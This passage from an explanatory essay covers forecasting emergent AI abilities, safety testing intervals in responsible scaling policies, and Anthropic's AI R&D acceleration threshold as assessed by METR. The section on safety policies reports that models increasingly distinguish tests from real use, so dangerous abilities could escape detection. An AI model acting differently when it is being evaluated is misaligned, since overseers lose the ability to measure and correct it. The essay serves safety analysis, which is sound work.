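The forecast applies only to models pretrained on the same mix of data as the small models. Suppose the developer adds more mathematics to the large model's pretraining data, a change that would have raised accuracy at 10²² FLOP from 42% to 54%. If the log-odds of accuracy rise by the same amount at every scale, and r and f stay the same, the crossover moves from 1.2 × 10²³ to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It moves up because more accurate models have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

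Suppose the developer instead adds examples of careful checking, which cut the share of right answers spoiled at 10²² FLOP from 10% to 7%, with a matching change at other scales. The crossover falls to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the largest of the three test models would already benefit. Lowering this one rate by three percentage points reduces the forecast by a factor of about 15.

Forecasting from scores on standard tests instead of compute, as observational scaling laws do, would solve part of the first problem. Better mathematics data would raise those scores as well as accuracy, so the forecast would partly adjust. Using test scores wouldn't solve the second problem, because standard tests may not measure how often a model changes right answers to wrong ones.

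Real training runs are sensitive to data in this way. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems and repeated the reinforcement learning. With the added problems, scores levelled off late in training, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute predicted too much improvement. Scores had stayed closer to a straight line when the model trained on the mathematics problems alone. The added problems also reversed the effect of training on the share of problems in one programming test that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

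Developers often change their data between small experiments and a large run, so they should measure a, r and f again after each change. Retraining the smallest models on the new data would take little compute compared with the large run. If r and f clearly differ from the old values, the developer needs a new forecast.

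## What has been inferred from emergence for forecasts and safety policy

Some researchers expect large models to acquire dangerous abilities without warning, while others think the arrival of advanced AI will be foreseeable. The benchmark results are not enough to support either conclusion.

### Abilities that may arrive unannounced

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that developers can predict a model's overall loss but not which abilities it will have. They compared overall loss to the average weather over a season, and a single ability to the weather on one day. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. The typical probability of the right token rises from 5% to 61%, but the average loss across all tokens falls by only 0.000025.

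One example from Ganguli and colleagues was a family of Google models that wrote short programs. The share of programs that worked rose very little as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when it doubled from 68 to 138 billion. They inferred that harmful abilities could also be absent from small models and appear in large ones.

They were right about loss, but their claim that nobody can predict specific abilities was too strong, since researchers have since forecast several. They also argued that developers can't test every use of a language model because people can ask it anything. As an example, the researchers had models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use that they strongly oppose and that few developers would have thought to test. This argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps, because an ability that grows gradually can still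 surprise a developer who never looked for it, and a better metric doesn't help if there is no test. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might discover emergent abilities only after releasing a model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that we should expect AI systems to change in kind as they grow, because such changes have happened often in AI and elsewhere. For example, uranium sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. His argument is a good reason to expect some surprises, but we can't use it to predict which abilities will appear or when.

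It also doesn't show that such changes are unpredictable. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, each fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, counting itself. That is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and at k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. As k approaches 1, the total rises sharply, but its inverse, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero. While building the first reactor in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers. They were measuring the cause of the sharp transition, so they were able to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself.

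### Whether advanced AI will be foreseeable

The opposite inference appears in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the critique by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. According to one of its headings, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) "will be foreseeable". Schaeffer was a little more cautious, saying that if such AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

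The critique showed that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps. But forecasting a new ability also requires choosing a relevant test in advance, finding a measure that improves steadily, extrapolating it correctly and working out what the result implies the model will be able to do. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that even multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

A smooth curve can also change slope. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year for three years and then by 20 a year. The graph has no jump, but after two years at the faster rate, a straight-line forecast based on the first three years is 20 points too low. To do better, a forecaster would have to know why the score was rising and notice that the causes had changed.

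### A forecast that metacognition will improve

Seth Herd, who has studied the neuroscience of human decision-making, made a forecast about metacognition in early 2026. Herd thinks language models are impressive at some tasks and incompetent at others largely because they lack people's habits of checking and managing their own thinking. Herd expects developers to narrow this gap soon, for these reasons:

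- Models are worse than people at metacognition.
- They already have many of the skills and internal signals they need, but use them poorly.
- Fairly simple training, prompting or added software could fix this.
- Developers have a commercial reason to try, since customers want reliable models.

Herd relies on one study for the comparison with people, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) by Kargupta and colleagues. It compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent more of their time thinking about how to approach the problem, while models often repeated checks. Prompting the models to use the most helpful kinds of thinking improved some results but made others worse almost as often. The gap between models and people may be smaller for newer models.

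The experiments on metacognitive training bear mainly on the second and third premises. They support the second, since Gemma 3 could detect far more injected concepts once researchers removed its tendency to refuse. They partly support the third, since models with 3 billion parameters or fewer have learned several kinds of monitoring, so developers need not wait for larger models before trying. But Park and colleagues' smallest model learned to monitor itself without answering more questions correctly. The ability to predict accuracy, which Yax and colleagues trained, mostly did not carry over to other subjects. Better monitoring in mathematics might therefore do little for a legal or ethical argument.

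Herd expects metacognitive skills to help with alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Models that catch their own errors would be more useful in alignment research, where people may not notice a plausible mistake. They might also stop before doing something that conflicts with most of their training and instructions. But the same skills would make models more capable and could speed up the development of AI that improves itself. They would also make a model with bad goals better at pursuing them. Herd thinks the benefits probably outweigh the risks, but is unsure.

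The experiments provide little evidence about this trade-off, because most of them tested models on mathematics, trivia or the detection of artificial disturbances. The 2023 work on moral self-correction comes closest, but its prompts specified which fault to avoid. A better test would be to train models to monitor themselves on ordinary tasks, then measure whether they abandon harmful plans more often without a reminder.

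### Safety policies and the gaps between tests

A model can acquire a dangerous ability between rounds of safety tests. Early safety policies, from 2023 and 2024, dealt with this by tying tests to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

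Whether these intervals are short enough depends on how early a warning sign appears. Snell and colleagues could forecast abilities using 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the abilities required, so testing at every fourfold increase would give early warning of only some abilities.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. All-or-nothing scores make this distance hard to judge, because a model that gets most steps of a long, dangerous task right can still fail the whole task almost every time and look harmless. Testers who scored the individual steps would see the danger much earlier.

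Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026 set capability levels, required specific safeguards at each, and included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and plans to publish regular risk reports. This approach allows for abilities that nobody thought to test in advance, but leaves more to the developer's judgement.

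A threshold can also be reached too late. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. A company that watches only for full automation could miss a gradual speed-up that is already dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected however often the developer tests for it. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which may adopt measures that don't work if they act on early evidence, but may act too late if they wait for better evidence.

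### Anthropic's threshold decision

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for the automation of AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must be likely to bring even greater acceleration.

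If compute keeps growing at its normal rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve at more than twice their normal rate. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Making two years' progress in one would require effective compute to grow 81-fold. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

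The main outside evidence on the actual rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing Anthropic employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

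Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

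Even a clear doubling of the past rate of progress might not meet Anthropic's threshold. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have raised the rate from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. This calculation is rough, and people with access to more evidence disagreed. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

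Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. In its public August risk report, it put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private version, it called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

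*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. On 9 November, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it said the company itself had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

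There is good reason to count expected acceleration, because confirming it takes time. If a company releases a model every three months and needs three models to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled, it will find out nine months after the change, having made 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Some of Anthropic's planned precautions, such as keeping and analysing complete logs of critical AI development, also take time to build.

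But a company that acts on expectations will add safeguards too late if its forecast is too low, and spend effort on a danger that isn't close if its forecast is too high. Anthropic's definition also leaves open how likely a doubling has to be before the company "expects" it. Suppose the central forecast is 1.8 times the normal rate, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then there is a 25% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. A company that looks only at the central forecast would not declare the threshold met, but one that acts on a 20% chance would.

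Recent forecasts give little reason for confidence. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Many outsiders had less evidence, because much of it came from models that Anthropic had not released.

Extending the recent trend could also mislead, since a gradual increase in automation can produce a steep increase in speed. Suppose AI makes people twelve times as fast at some research tasks and has no effect on the rest:

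| Share of research work that AI speeds up | Speed of the work as a whole |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.8 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times |

Faster research doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because experiments also need compute. Still, a forecaster who tracked the share of work that AI speeds up would be more likely to anticipate a rapid acceleration than one who tracked only benchmark scores. METR's staff learned that most of the current speed-up came from AI assisting people, but there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

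Outsiders can't yet check the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the removed evidence included forecasts for future models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Anthropic could protect those details and still let others judge its forecasting by giving an outside evaluator its predicted scores for each model before training. The evaluator could later publish how far off the predictions were.
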